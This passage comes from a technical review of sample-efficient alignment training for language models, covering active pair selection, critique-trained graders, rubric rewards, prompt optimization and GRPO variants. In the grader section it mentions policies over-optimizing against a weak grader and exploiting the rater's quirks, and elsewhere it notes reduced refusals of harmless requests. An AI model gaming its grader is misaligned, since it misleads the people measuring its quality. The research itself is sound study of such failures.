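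The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what this projection requires. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline labels that match $n$ online ones, and dividing by $n$ gives the gain:

$$\text{gain}(n) \propto n^{\,b_{\text{online}}/b_{\text{offline}}\,-\,1}$$

From 20,000 to a million labels, $n$ grows by a factor of 50, while the gain has to grow by a factor of 100, from 10 to 1,000. This requires an exponent of log 100 / log 50, or about 1.18, so $b_{\text{online}}$ has to be about 2.2 times $b_{\text{offline}}$. If it were only 1.6 times as large, the gain would grow by a factor of 50^0.6, or about 10, and reach about 100. The headline figure could therefore be ten times too high even if the online method improves considerably faster than the offline one.

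The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data, since a billion labels is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment. The formula assumes that every algorithm would win all its comparisons given enough labels, but Hou and colleagues saw the benefits of ordinary RLHF nearly level off. If offline RLHF stopped improving at a win rate of, say, 75%, no number of labels would let it catch up with a better method, and a ratio of labels would be meaningless. If the online method also levelled off, its advantage might amount to a few points of win rate rather than a 1,000-fold saving in labels.

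### What other experiments attribute to the choice

Three of the researchers behind the tenfold result had already tested the idea on reward models in 2024, with other colleagues. Their paper, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), found that choosing queries with an ensemble-like model of uncertainty gave high performance with far fewer queries. They did not train the policy, which limits how good its answers can become.

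Later that year, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined active choice with continuous training of the policy. Its algorithm, SEA, selects the first answer by Thompson sampling (1933). It picks one member of an ensemble at random and takes the answer that member scores highest. This gives an answer that might be excellent a chance whenever the chosen member rates it highly. As the members come to agree, the choice settles on reliably good answers. For the second answer, SEA looks for the one whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome.

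Liu and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize text. SEA reached the same win rates as ordinary online DPO with between a fifth and a half of the labels. This gain of two to five times is not directly comparable with DeepMind's factor of ten, because SEA was compared with an online method, which already needs fewer labels than an offline one. Part of SEA's gain also comes from using its own ensemble, instead of the rater, to label pairs in some updates. When the researchers removed that feature from the smallest model's training, active choice still improved on random pairs, but by less.

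In SEA's experiments, choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome, as DeepMind does, produced a worse final policy than also requiring one answer to look good. This may be because of how the policy learns. SEA's policy trains on the pairs it sends to the rater, and it mostly learns from a pair of poor answers which one to avoid. DeepMind's policy also learns from the best and worst of the sixteen answers according to the reward model, so DeepMind can choose pairs for the rater purely to improve the reward model.

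Small details of a rule can also change which comparisons it selects. Liu and colleagues measured disagreement in this test by the variance of the reward gap, while DeepMind uses the variance of the predicted choice. If three members predict gaps of 3, 5 and 7, the variance of the gap is large, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.95, 0.993 and 0.999, so the rater's choice is almost certain. Gaps of −1, 0 and 1 have a quarter of that variance, yet the probabilities range from 0.27 to 0.73. A rule based on the variance of the gap would still select the first comparison over the second.

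Other active methods have a less consistent record. Liu and colleagues also tested XPO, the optimistic version of DPO, and APL, which selects pairs using the rewards implied by the policy's own probabilities. APL needed significantly fewer labels than random choice with the one-billion-parameter model, but its advantage almost vanished with the largest model. XPO helped slightly with the smallest model and fell behind with the larger ones. These labels came from a reward model that always gives the same verdict on a given pair. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, provided the labels instead, APL learned quickly at first but finished behind random choice, while XPO finished ahead of it. SEA came first with both raters, but a method's ranking can evidently depend on the rater.

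*Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026), which also studies online DPO, reports little or no benefit from active selection over random sampling with models of up to seven billion parameters. It attributes this to the variety of answers that the current policy already produces and to what modern models have learned in pre-training. If a random pair is usually informative, choosing carefully can add little. The experiments covered only one selection rule, which chooses prompts by entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and then filters pairs by their reward gap. Unlike variance across an ensemble, entropy alone cannot distinguish a lack of data from a genuine tie. The DeepMind team tried online training without a separate reward model and could not make it competitive. These results suggest that active selection depends on a good estimate of what the reward model does not know, and that adding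 it to DPO without such an estimate brings little benefit.

### Using past comparisons to direct exploration

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate this uncertainty without an ensemble. Their method, DEPO, describes how two answers differ by a list of 512 numbers, $\psi$, taken from a language model's internal activity. A matrix $V$ keeps a running total of the differences that earlier comparisons have covered. The uncertainty about a new pair is then

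$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the scale. With a single number instead of 512, $V$ might start at 1 and grow by 1 with each comparison of that type. After 99 such comparisons, it would be 100, and the uncertainty would be a tenth of its original value. A difference that no comparison had covered would keep its full uncertainty.

DEPO adds $b$ to a training bonus that affects what the policy writes next, rather than using $b$ to select a pair from a list of candidates. In the version that the researchers run, the bonus for an answer is $\sigma(u+b)$, where $u$ is the answer's reward as implied by the policy. The slope of $\sigma$ at $u+b$ determines how strongly the bonus pushes the policy toward that answer. Raising $b$ from 0 to 1 weakens the push from 0.25 to 0.20 for an answer with $u$ = 0, but nearly doubles it, from 0.10 to 0.20, for an answer that training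 has already lowered to $u$ = −2. The formula therefore mainly helps answers that training has made much less likely on little evidence. This fits the problem that Zhang and colleagues set out to solve, which is that a policy may stop producing good answers after a few unlucky comparisons.

On prompts like those used in training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained for three rounds had a win rate over the starting model of 74.1% with DEPO, 72.9% with XPO and 72.5% with plain DPO. DEPO's lead was larger on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 general prompts with reference answers. DEPO scored 41.6%, XPO 38.2% and DPO 36.1%. In a separate programming experiment, where the better program was the one that passed more tests, the model trained with DEPO solved 18.8% of medium problems and the one trained with DPO solved 14.5%. All methods trained for the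 same number of rounds, so the experiments measured the improvement in quality for a given amount of feedback, but not how many labels DEPO would save.

In the theory of greedy sampling and XPO, each comparison includes an answer from the reference model. Zhang and colleagues tested this choice by pairing an answer from the previous round's policy with one from the starting model. After three rounds, the average reward was −2.63, compared with 0.21 when both answers came from the current policy. This is probably because the starting model's answers become too easy to beat, so the comparisons no longer help to separate good answers from better ones.

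### When to ask at all

DeepMind's algorithm and SEA choose a pair for each prompt, but a prompt may not need a rater at all. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use an ensemble to decide which prompts to send to the rater and which to label automatically. The policy writes twenty answers to each prompt, and each of twenty ensemble members picks its favourite. If $\hat p_j$ is the share of members that pick answer $j$, the disagreement is the vote entropy:

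$$-\sum_j \hat p_j \ln \hat p_j$$

A unanimous vote scores 0, a split of 16 to 4 scores 0.50, and an even split between two answers scores 0.69. In each batch of 128 prompts, AERO finds the cut-off that best separates high scores from low ones. Prompts above the cut-off go to the rater. For the rest, AERO takes the pair of answers that the ensemble can rank most confidently and uses that ranking as the label. These synthetic labels train only the policy, because training the ensemble on them would reinforce its errors.

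AERO also tries to avoid near-ties. Entropy is highest when a prediction is 50%, so AERO discards a pair if the average entropy of the members' individual predictions is above 0.6. It would discard a pair with predictions of 0.52, 0.5 and 0.48, which have an average entropy of 0.69, but keep one with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which have an average of 0.45.

The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model three times with each of the main methods, using a different random seed each time. The labels, rollouts and computing time below are totals for the three runs. The last column gives the AlpacaEval 2 score, corrected for answer length.

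| Method | Labels | Rollouts | GPU-hours | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERO | 81,800 | 3.84 million | about 160 | 11.7% ± 0.4 |
| SEA | 135,900 | 3.84 million | about 170 | 11.5% ± 0.5 |
| Online DPO | 192,000 | 0.38 million | about 67 | 8.8% (one run) |

AERO used 40% fewer labels than SEA to reach about the same score. It used 57% fewer labels than online DPO, but ten times as many rollouts. The extra computation took only about one GPU-hour for every 1,200 labels saved, though it would take longer with a larger policy or longer answers.

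Using fewer labels proves little about choosing them well, since the ensemble labelled the other prompts without the rater. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran a version that sent the same share of prompts to the rater but picked them at random. At every label budget both versions shared, the average win rate was higher when the ensemble's disagreement determined which prompts went to the rater. AERO also did better over the whole range of budgets in each of the three pairs of runs. This is good evidence that the choice of prompts itself matters, at least for a small model and an artificial rater.

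The cut-off seems far from optimal. In single runs, sending the rater only the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement used 10,400 labels and gave a win rate of 66.2%, while sending 65% used 39,800 labels and gave 66.8%. The ensemble may have found the few prompts that mattered, or this model may have needed few labels of any kind. Testing a random 15% of prompts would help to decide between these explanations, but the published control tested random selection only at AERO's usual share, a little under half.

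Agreement within the ensemble was also an unreliable sign that a label was correct. Only 76.4% of the 6,381 synthetic labels that the researchers checked matched the rater's. The rater in this experiment had no randomness, so the other 23.6% were errors, even though AERO had chosen the pairs on which the ensemble was most confident. Because the ensemble's members share the same underlying text model, they can all make the same error, and no measure of their disagreement would reveal it.

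With the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO and SEA both scored 44.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and online DPO scored 40.5%. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, the style-corrected scores were 17.2% for AERO, 15.8% for SEA and 17.7% for online DPO. The model scored 17.0% before any of this training, and the margins of error overlap substantially. The training therefore made no clear difference to quality on Arena-Hard, so saving labels is of little value there.

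### Would it work with human raters?

None of the experiments with SEA, DEPO, AERO or DeepMind's algorithm collected choices from people during training. Zhao and Jun tested their rule on real-world preference datasets, which cannot show how raters would respond to new pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compares several rules for selecting pairs, also gets its annotations from a judge model. Singhal and colleagues list real human feedback as future work.

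Asghari and colleagues argue that their simulated rater is a demanding substitute for human raters because Gemini 1.5 Pro is far larger than the policy and makes correspondingly complex choices. They have a point, since a small model cannot simply copy such a rater's preferences. But the simulation favors the method in other ways. The rater's choices exactly follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learned reward model also assumes, and its underlying preferences stay the same throughout labeling. The same rater also grades the final policy, so exploiting the rater's quirks counts as an improvement.

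Human judgements are less orderly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without a real opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question suggests. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned systematically in particular directions. In 18.6% of cases, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. An ensemble can cope with pure noise because its members gradually learn to predict an even split, and the algorithm then stops requesting labels for those comparisons. A consistent bias is harder to deal with because the members would learn it as a preference and agree on it.

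Raters also differ in reliability, which simulations with a single rater leave out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that choose the annotator together with the comparison. For example, a difficult medical question might be worth asking only if a doctor is available. DeepMind's rule would send the question to any rater if the ensemble's predictions were far enough apart.

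Active choice could work better with people than with a simulator, because favouring answers with different meanings might give raters easier decisions. A person has no real basis for choosing between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and such pairs probably produce many of the arbitrary judgements that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. But the answers on which the ensemble's predictions differ could be the long technical ones that people also find hardest to judge. Only a trial with people can show which effect is larger.

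Frequent updates are also a practical obstacle. DeepMind's algorithm updates its models after every 64 labels, so 20,000 labels require about 312 consecutive rounds. If labels arrived once a week, as in the contract Lambert describes, this would take six years. Larger batches would shorten the process but make it more like periodic RLHF. A popular chatbot could collect 64 choices very quickly from its users, and ChatGPT does sometimes ask users to compare two answers. However, Liu and colleagues found that picking pairs purely for their uncertainty produced the worst answers during training, and in a live product, users would receive those answers.

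## Can written feedback replace many ratings?

An expert who reads a story closely enough to rate it usually notices what is wrong with it, but the rating leaves that out. Suppose any of 20 common faults, such as stilted dialogue or a predictable ending, could explain a poor rating. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If a noisy comparison provides only 0.16 bits, finding the fault would take at least 27 comparisons, while one sentence of criticism can name it.

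A written comment is useful only to a learner that can already understand it. A language model has been trained on enough writing about fiction to recognise predictable endings in other stories after someone points one out, so one comment can affect how it treats many answers. Comments also help when scores give a policy little to learn from. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) notes that comments mainly help when the first attempt fails.

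Earlier methods trained the policy on comments directly. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* describes preference labels as low-resolution. In its method, a model revises its answers using comments and then trains on the revisions. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, 2024) reports matching PPO on summarization with 20% of the samples. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained to follow criticism may follow it even when the criticism is wrong.

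### Improving the grader

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use criticism to train the grader instead. Benton works at Anthropic, and Ye took part in its fellowship programme for safety research. They are interested in tasks such as alignment research, where a few experts can judge an answer well but could never read the 100,000 or so answers that a policy writes during RL. A weaker language model grades those answers, and the expert's effort goes into improving it:

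1. The policy trains against the weak grader until the expert's scores for its answers start to fall.
2. Training stops, and the expert criticises a sample of the policy's latest answers.
3. The researchers use the criticism to update the grader, through a new prompt or through fine-tuning, and training resumes.

They stopped promptly because they found over-optimization hard to reverse. The fine-tuned graders held up better, so for those they made an update every few hundred steps.

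In the experiments, a strong language model serves as the expert. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, writes 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 criticises them and scores them out of 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reads a proposal for an alignment research project and plans the best first experiment that a researcher could finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 writes a report on the plan and scores it on a scale where 50 is the level of a median alignment researcher. In both settings, the weak grader and the policy start out as the same model.

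Ye and Benton measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

Each $S$ is the expert's average score for a policy's answers to prompts outside the training set. $S_{\text{start}}$ is the untrained policy's score, and $S_{\text{direct}}$ is the score of a policy trained on the expert's own score for every rollout. Direct training raised scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so a method that raised story scores by 19.5 points would recover 50% of the gap. The upper end of the gap is somewhat arbitrary because Ye and Benton stopped direct training by hand when the policy's answers began to lose variety.

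| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weak grader | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with rewritten prompts | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

### Rewriting the grader's prompt

Opus writes a new prompt using ten of the policy's answers, its own grading of each, and the weak grader's. It turns these into a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. For stories, Opus writes 20 candidate rubrics. Ye and Benton keep the three whose scores agree best with the expert's and combine their results.

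Ye and Benton measure agreement by comparing scores for answers to the same prompt. If the expert gives three stories 60, 50 and 40 and the weak grader gives them 90, 85 and 80, the correlation is 1. The weak grader's higher scores do no harm, because GRPO uses only the differences within a group. If the weak grader instead gives them 80, 90 and 85, the correlation is −0.5, and training would on balance favour the worse stories. In theory, a positive correlation means that a small update should raise the expert's scores, but the forecasts were too optimistic and often predicted a rise while scores were falling. Ye and Benton suspect that this is because a policy can suddenly start giving rambling or incoherent answers.

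Most of the expert samples go to measuring agreement and checking for over-optimization. Choosing among rubrics requires 800 graded stories and each check requires another 100, while a rubric draws on only ten. These measurements use the scores, not the comments, so even in this version of the method the expert mostly supplies ratings.

For stories, four rounds of rubric-writing used about 3,000 expert samples and recovered up to 35% of the gap, though scores barely rose after the first update. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the original grader. The difference between 35% and 39% is less than one point on the expert's scale, and training against the original grader also uses the expert only to decide when to stop, so the 30-fold saving is not evidence that the feedback helped. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit guidance on grading.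 Haiku and Opus also come from the same company and may score work similarly, which would make the original grader look better than it would against a human expert.

### Fine-tuning the grader

Training the grader to reproduce the expert's whole critique, including the score, worked much better. For stories, the largest budget was 20,000 critiques at the start and 10,000 more at each update, and the smallest was 3,000 and 1,500. The first batch has to be large because the Qwen grader's agreement with the expert fell after a little fine-tuning and rose only with further training. With Haiku, the smallest budget was enough to close the whole gap.

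These are still large numbers for human experts. If 3,000 samples are 50 times fewer than direct training uses, direct training uses about 150,000. A twentieth of that is 7,500, and a third is 50,000. If a person took 15 minutes to criticise each story, 7,500 critiques would take about a year of full-time work, and 50,000 would take nearly seven years.

Criticism of the policy's newer answers seems to matter too. Ye and Benton took the story graders from successive rounds and used each to train a new policy from the beginning. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the starting policy's. After several hundred steps, the later graders agreed better, and those from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, while the first round's did not. The later graders had also learned from more critiques in total, but if that were the main reason, they should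 have agreed better on the early answers too.

### Comments or scores?

To see what the comments contributed, Ye and Benton trained another story grader on scores alone, using as many stories as the largest budget. Each update brought the grader back into agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimized against it again within 200 steps. A grader that learned from the comments without the scores did as well as one that learned from both, recovering about 80% of the gap on the smallest budget.

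The comparison is imperfect because the score-only grader produced a number directly, while the others reasoned about the story first. That reasoning alone may have made them harder to exploit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a test without this difference, using critiques written by people. All its graders write a critique before choosing between two answers. Some were rewarded only for making the right choice, and others also for making the same core arguments as the human critic. With two base models, of seven and eight billion parameters, the graders trained on human critiques did consistently better on new examples. This supports the value of written comments, although the test covered only the graders, not policies trained with them.

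Ye and Benton's results also depend on Opus, which supplies both the criticism and the final marks. A policy that recovers the whole gap writes stories that Opus marks highly, but no human readers checked whether the stories were better. Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two seeds, and runs on identical data sometimes differed considerably. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 8% and 80%, but smaller differences between methods mean little.

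### Choosing what to criticise

Ye and Benton tried to focus scarce criticism on answers that the weak grader judges badly, but the resulting rubrics agreed with the expert no better than rubrics based on randomly picked answers. They had a pool of about 100 answers. In one test, the weak grader scored each answer ten times, and they picked the answers whose scores varied most relative to their average. In another, they picked the answers on which the weak grader and the expert disagreed most. Two rubrics written from the same answers differed by more than the selection methods did on average.

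DeepMind's algorithm did benefit from picking pairs by the variance of its ensemble's predictions, probably mainly because the effect of its choices accumulates over thousands of labels, all of which train the reward model. A rubric, by contrast, condenses about ten answers into one prompt, and chance differences in wording can easily matter more than which answers were chosen.

The two kinds of variance also differ. Repeated scores from one grader measure how consistent it is, so a grader that gives every clichéd story 85 has no variance, however wrong that score is. An ensemble's members may still disagree about those stories. This cannot be the whole explanation, because picking the answers on which the grader and the expert disagree most would catch the clichéd stories, and that did not help either. It would not have saved the expert any time anyway, since the expert has to grade the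 whole pool first.

Ye and Benton judged the selection methods only by the grader's agreement with the expert, without training policies on the results. They also did not try selection with fine-tuning, where the grader learns from thousands of critiques, a setup much closer to DeepMind's.

### From a constitution to rubrics

A written rule can apply to any number of answers, unlike criticism of a single answer. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to produce both example answers for fine-tuning and preference labels. Training on a model's judgements instead of people's, called AI feedback, keeps human effort from growing with the number of comparisons. However, if the model misinterprets a principle, it will repeat the mistake across the whole dataset.

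The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts Constitutional AI among the first attempts to make unspoken standards explicit. It also describes rule-based rewards, a 2024 method that broke safe behaviour down into small statements for a model to check. The method greatly reduced refusals of harmless requests while keeping the policy helpful.

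Later methods write a separate rubric for every prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, calculate the reward for an answer as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if a judge model finds that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, this is RLVR.

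One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, with weights that total 5.3. Two essential criteria, using the formula and recommending the safe dose, have a weight of 1.0 each. Three important criteria, which include showing the arithmetic and using the patient's data, have 0.7 each. One optional criterion has 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall has 0.9.

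An answer that recommends all 780 could earn credit for the formula, the arithmetic and the data, for a score of 2.4/5.3 = 0.45. An answer that only recommends 150 would earn credit for the dose and for avoiding the pitfall, for a score of 1.9/5.3 = 0.36. The weighted sum would therefore score the dangerous answer higher. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle, and they got better results overall by showing the judge model the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10.

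They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote the criteria. The runs in the last three rows used rubrics with a single overall rating.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
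| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone provided 7.8 of the 12 points that separate the best result from plain ratings. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model derived from reference answers, so experts who have already written good answers may not need to write rubrics. Either way, experts do the work once for each prompt, and the judge can then grade every rollout. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the judge both during training and in the HealthBench test, which may have inflated the results. But a model trained on science questions also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, by up to 7% relative to training on plain ratings.

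A rubric written before training covers only the faults its writer expected, and the policy may learn to satisfy it superficially. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria there is some true reward that the criteria miss completely. They use it to argue against single scores, but it applies equally to fixed rubrics. The proof shows only that such a reward exists, not that people's actual preferences resemble it.

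Several newer methods therefore revise the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has a strong model compare pairs of answers and add criteria for differences that the rubric missed. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer together with the policy. For a problem about a rectangle's area, early rubrics mostly checked the outcome, while later ones asked for specific steps, such as the equation $A = 24x - x^2$. Between training steps 50 and 700, the share of criteria that named a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. Such criteria are easier to check, but the increase does not prove that the rubrics separate good answers from bad ones.

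*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) addresses this by testing competing rubrics on pairs of artificial answers. It reports that this produces better policies, but each prompt needs its own rounds of revision, and the model that compares the answers may misjudge things it cannot verify, such as complex code. *EnGRICH* (2026) comes closest to Ye and Benton's aim. It learns to write rubrics from a limited number of human critiques, then applies them to preference data that has no critiques.

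### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

Written feedback may be so informative that a developer doesn't need to train the policy at all. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that improves the policy's prompt without changing its weights. The method runs the current prompt on a few tasks and collects the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages or the criteria an answer failed. A language model reads all this and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

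GEPA then picks a prompt from the pool to improve. It considers prompts with the best score on at least one task, and favours those that lead on many. If prompt A solves nine tasks out of ten and prompt B solves only the tenth, always building on the best prompt overall would abandon B, but GEPA can still develop whatever made B work. On four benchmarks, this approach raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best prompt overall.

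With Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 using about 3,900 rollouts per benchmark. GRPO reached 48.9 with 24,000. The largest reduction in rollouts was on an instruction-following test, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678, 35 times fewer than GRPO used. However, over 90% of GEPA's total lead came from two benchmarks in which the model has to search several documents for evidence. On one of them, the original prompt was only an instruction to turn a question and a summary into a query. GEPA's version included an explanation that the query should find information missing from the first search. Much of the gain may therefore have come from explaining the task properly. On AIME-2025, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%.

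GEPA also received more information than GRPO, which learned only from scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that richer feedback could explain such a result whether a method changes prompts or weights. Ye and Benton's experiments are a useful check because they gave both kinds of method written feedback from the expert. With budgets of hundreds to thousands of expert samples, prompt optimization recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% of it for research plans. Fine-tuned graders did far better, though usually with more expert samples.

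GEPA also failed on a task closer to everyday alignment. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used it to try to make Qwen3-8B approve of people's actions only as often as human respondents do. With a budget of about 8,000 scored attempts, GEPA never found an instruction that improved on the original.

The two approaches can also work together. In *P^2O* (2026), GEPA searches for prompts that help the policy solve problems it keeps failing, while GRPO trains the weights. The combination reached higher validation accuracy than GRPO alone, and the number of problems the policy could not solve fell steadily during training.

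## How can each attempt by the model teach it more?

When a program marks answers right or wrong, GRPO learns only from mixed groups, in which some rollouts succeed and others fail. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that eight rollouts form a mixed group is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

A group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of including both successes and failures if the policy solves the problem half the time, but only a 34% chance if it solves the problem 95% of the time. About two thirds of the groups for the easier problem therefore give the policy nothing to learn from. This waste tends to grow during training, because an improving policy succeeds on every attempt for more of its problems.

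In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) report that RL succeeded in one run and failed in another, largely, they think, because of wasted groups. They trained looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times, using a version of GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. In the first run, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, about 30% of the policy's rollouts were correct at the start. After 140 updates, its test score had risen from 35.3% to 47.3%. The second run used a more thoroughly trained policy on the harder competition problems of MATH, and about 77% of its rollouts were correct at the start. Its score went from 55.7% to 55.2%, a change within the margin of error, and its updates were about a fifth as large as those in the first run.

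The average solve rate can explain this only if difficulty varies a lot between problems. If the policy had a 77% chance on every problem, 88% of its groups would be mixed. If it solved 70% of the problems 98% of the time and the rest 28% of the time, the average would still be 77%, but only 38% of groups would be mixed. Marchenko and colleagues do not report the actual share of mixed groups. The first run also started before the training stage that gave the model most of its mathematical ability, so it had more room to improve.

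### Replacing uninformative prompts

One remedy is to discard uniform groups and draw new prompts until the batch is full. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, call this dynamic sampling. They keep GRPO's advantages but add a condition on each group of $G$ rollouts:

$$0 < \text{number of correct rollouts} < G$$

"DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale" reports training Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 17,000 mathematics problems and testing it on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Several other changes raised this to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. Ignoring rollouts that hit the length limit added 6 points, the most of any change besides dynamic sampling. GRPO had been penalising these rollouts as wrong even when the reasoning was sound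 but unfinished.

Dynamic sampling saves updates by using more rollouts for each one. Yu and colleagues used 512 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt, or 8,192 rollouts. If half the groups are uniform, filling the batch takes about 16,384. The model learns nothing from the discarded rollouts. Updates are less noisy because each one averages over a full batch of useful groups, but a larger batch without filtering should have a similar effect. DAPO overtook an earlier DeepSeek result of 47% on the same base model with half as many updates, but it did not necessarily use half as many rollouts.

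The extra rollouts may add little time. When a system waits for every rollout to finish before it updates the policy, the longest rollouts determine the wait, and extra short ones can run alongside them. Yu and colleagues report that dynamic sampling barely affected total training time and that the policy reached the same performance sooner. The extra rollouts would add more time on a system that keeps its processors busy throughout.

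The gain may not carry over to other settings. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling with eight rollouts per prompt improved the training objective but not accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave the wrong ones. However, DAPO removes whole groups of answers, so the experiment may have tested a different procedure.

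Dynamic sampling also discards most of the hardest problems. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 rollouts contain at least one success only 15% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and adapts the sampling to each problem instead. This takes a lot of compute for very hard problems, since finding one success at a 1% solve rate takes 100 rollouts on average.

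### Correcting GRPO's weights

GRPO also gives some rollouts more influence than others for questionable reasons. Leaving out clipping, rollout $y_i$ contributes this to the update:

$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}|x,y_{i,<t})$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the rollout's length in tokens, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that dividing by $|y_i|$ and by $s$ biases training. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both:

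$$\sum_t (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}|x,y_{i,<t})$$

Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. GRPO pushes down the probability of each token in the short answer with a strength of 0.0058, and in the long one with a strength of only 0.00058. Training therefore favours longer wrong answers and, for the same reason, shorter right ones. Liu and colleagues show that this bias may cause part of the growth in answer length during RL, which many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

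Dividing by $s$ changes how much each problem counts. If one rollout in 16 is correct, $s$ is 0.24, and if half are correct, it is 0.5, so the division roughly doubles the weight of the harder problem relative to the easier one. It does the same for a problem with 15 correct rollouts, from which the model has little left to learn. Researchers disagree about whether hard problems should get extra weight. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) modifies DAPO, which keeps the division, to give rare correct answers to hard problems even more weight.

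Dr. GRPO saves tokens without requiring extra computation. Liu and colleagues report that it stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer while maintaining reasoning performance. They used it to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model in 27 hours on eight GPUs, and the model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. That result also depends on the training problems, the prompt format and a base model that was already good at mathematics, so it doesn't measure how much the corrected formula helps.

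DAPO corrects the length bias too, by averaging over all the tokens in a group instead of over each rollout separately. This added only one point on AIME, though Yu and colleagues also found that it made training more stable.

### Using older rollouts

Like PPO, GRPO can make several updates from each batch of rollouts. Yu and colleagues generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 parts, and made one update on each part. By the last part, the policy had changed 15 times since it generated the rollouts.

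PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t$, also called an importance weight, corrects for the change. If the old policy chose a token 10% of the time and the current one would choose it 15% of the time, the old rollouts contain it too rarely. A weight of 1.5 makes up for this. When $\rho_t$ is far from 1, however, a few tokens can dominate the update, which is why PPO and GRPO clip it. With $A$ as the advantage, each token contributes

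$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

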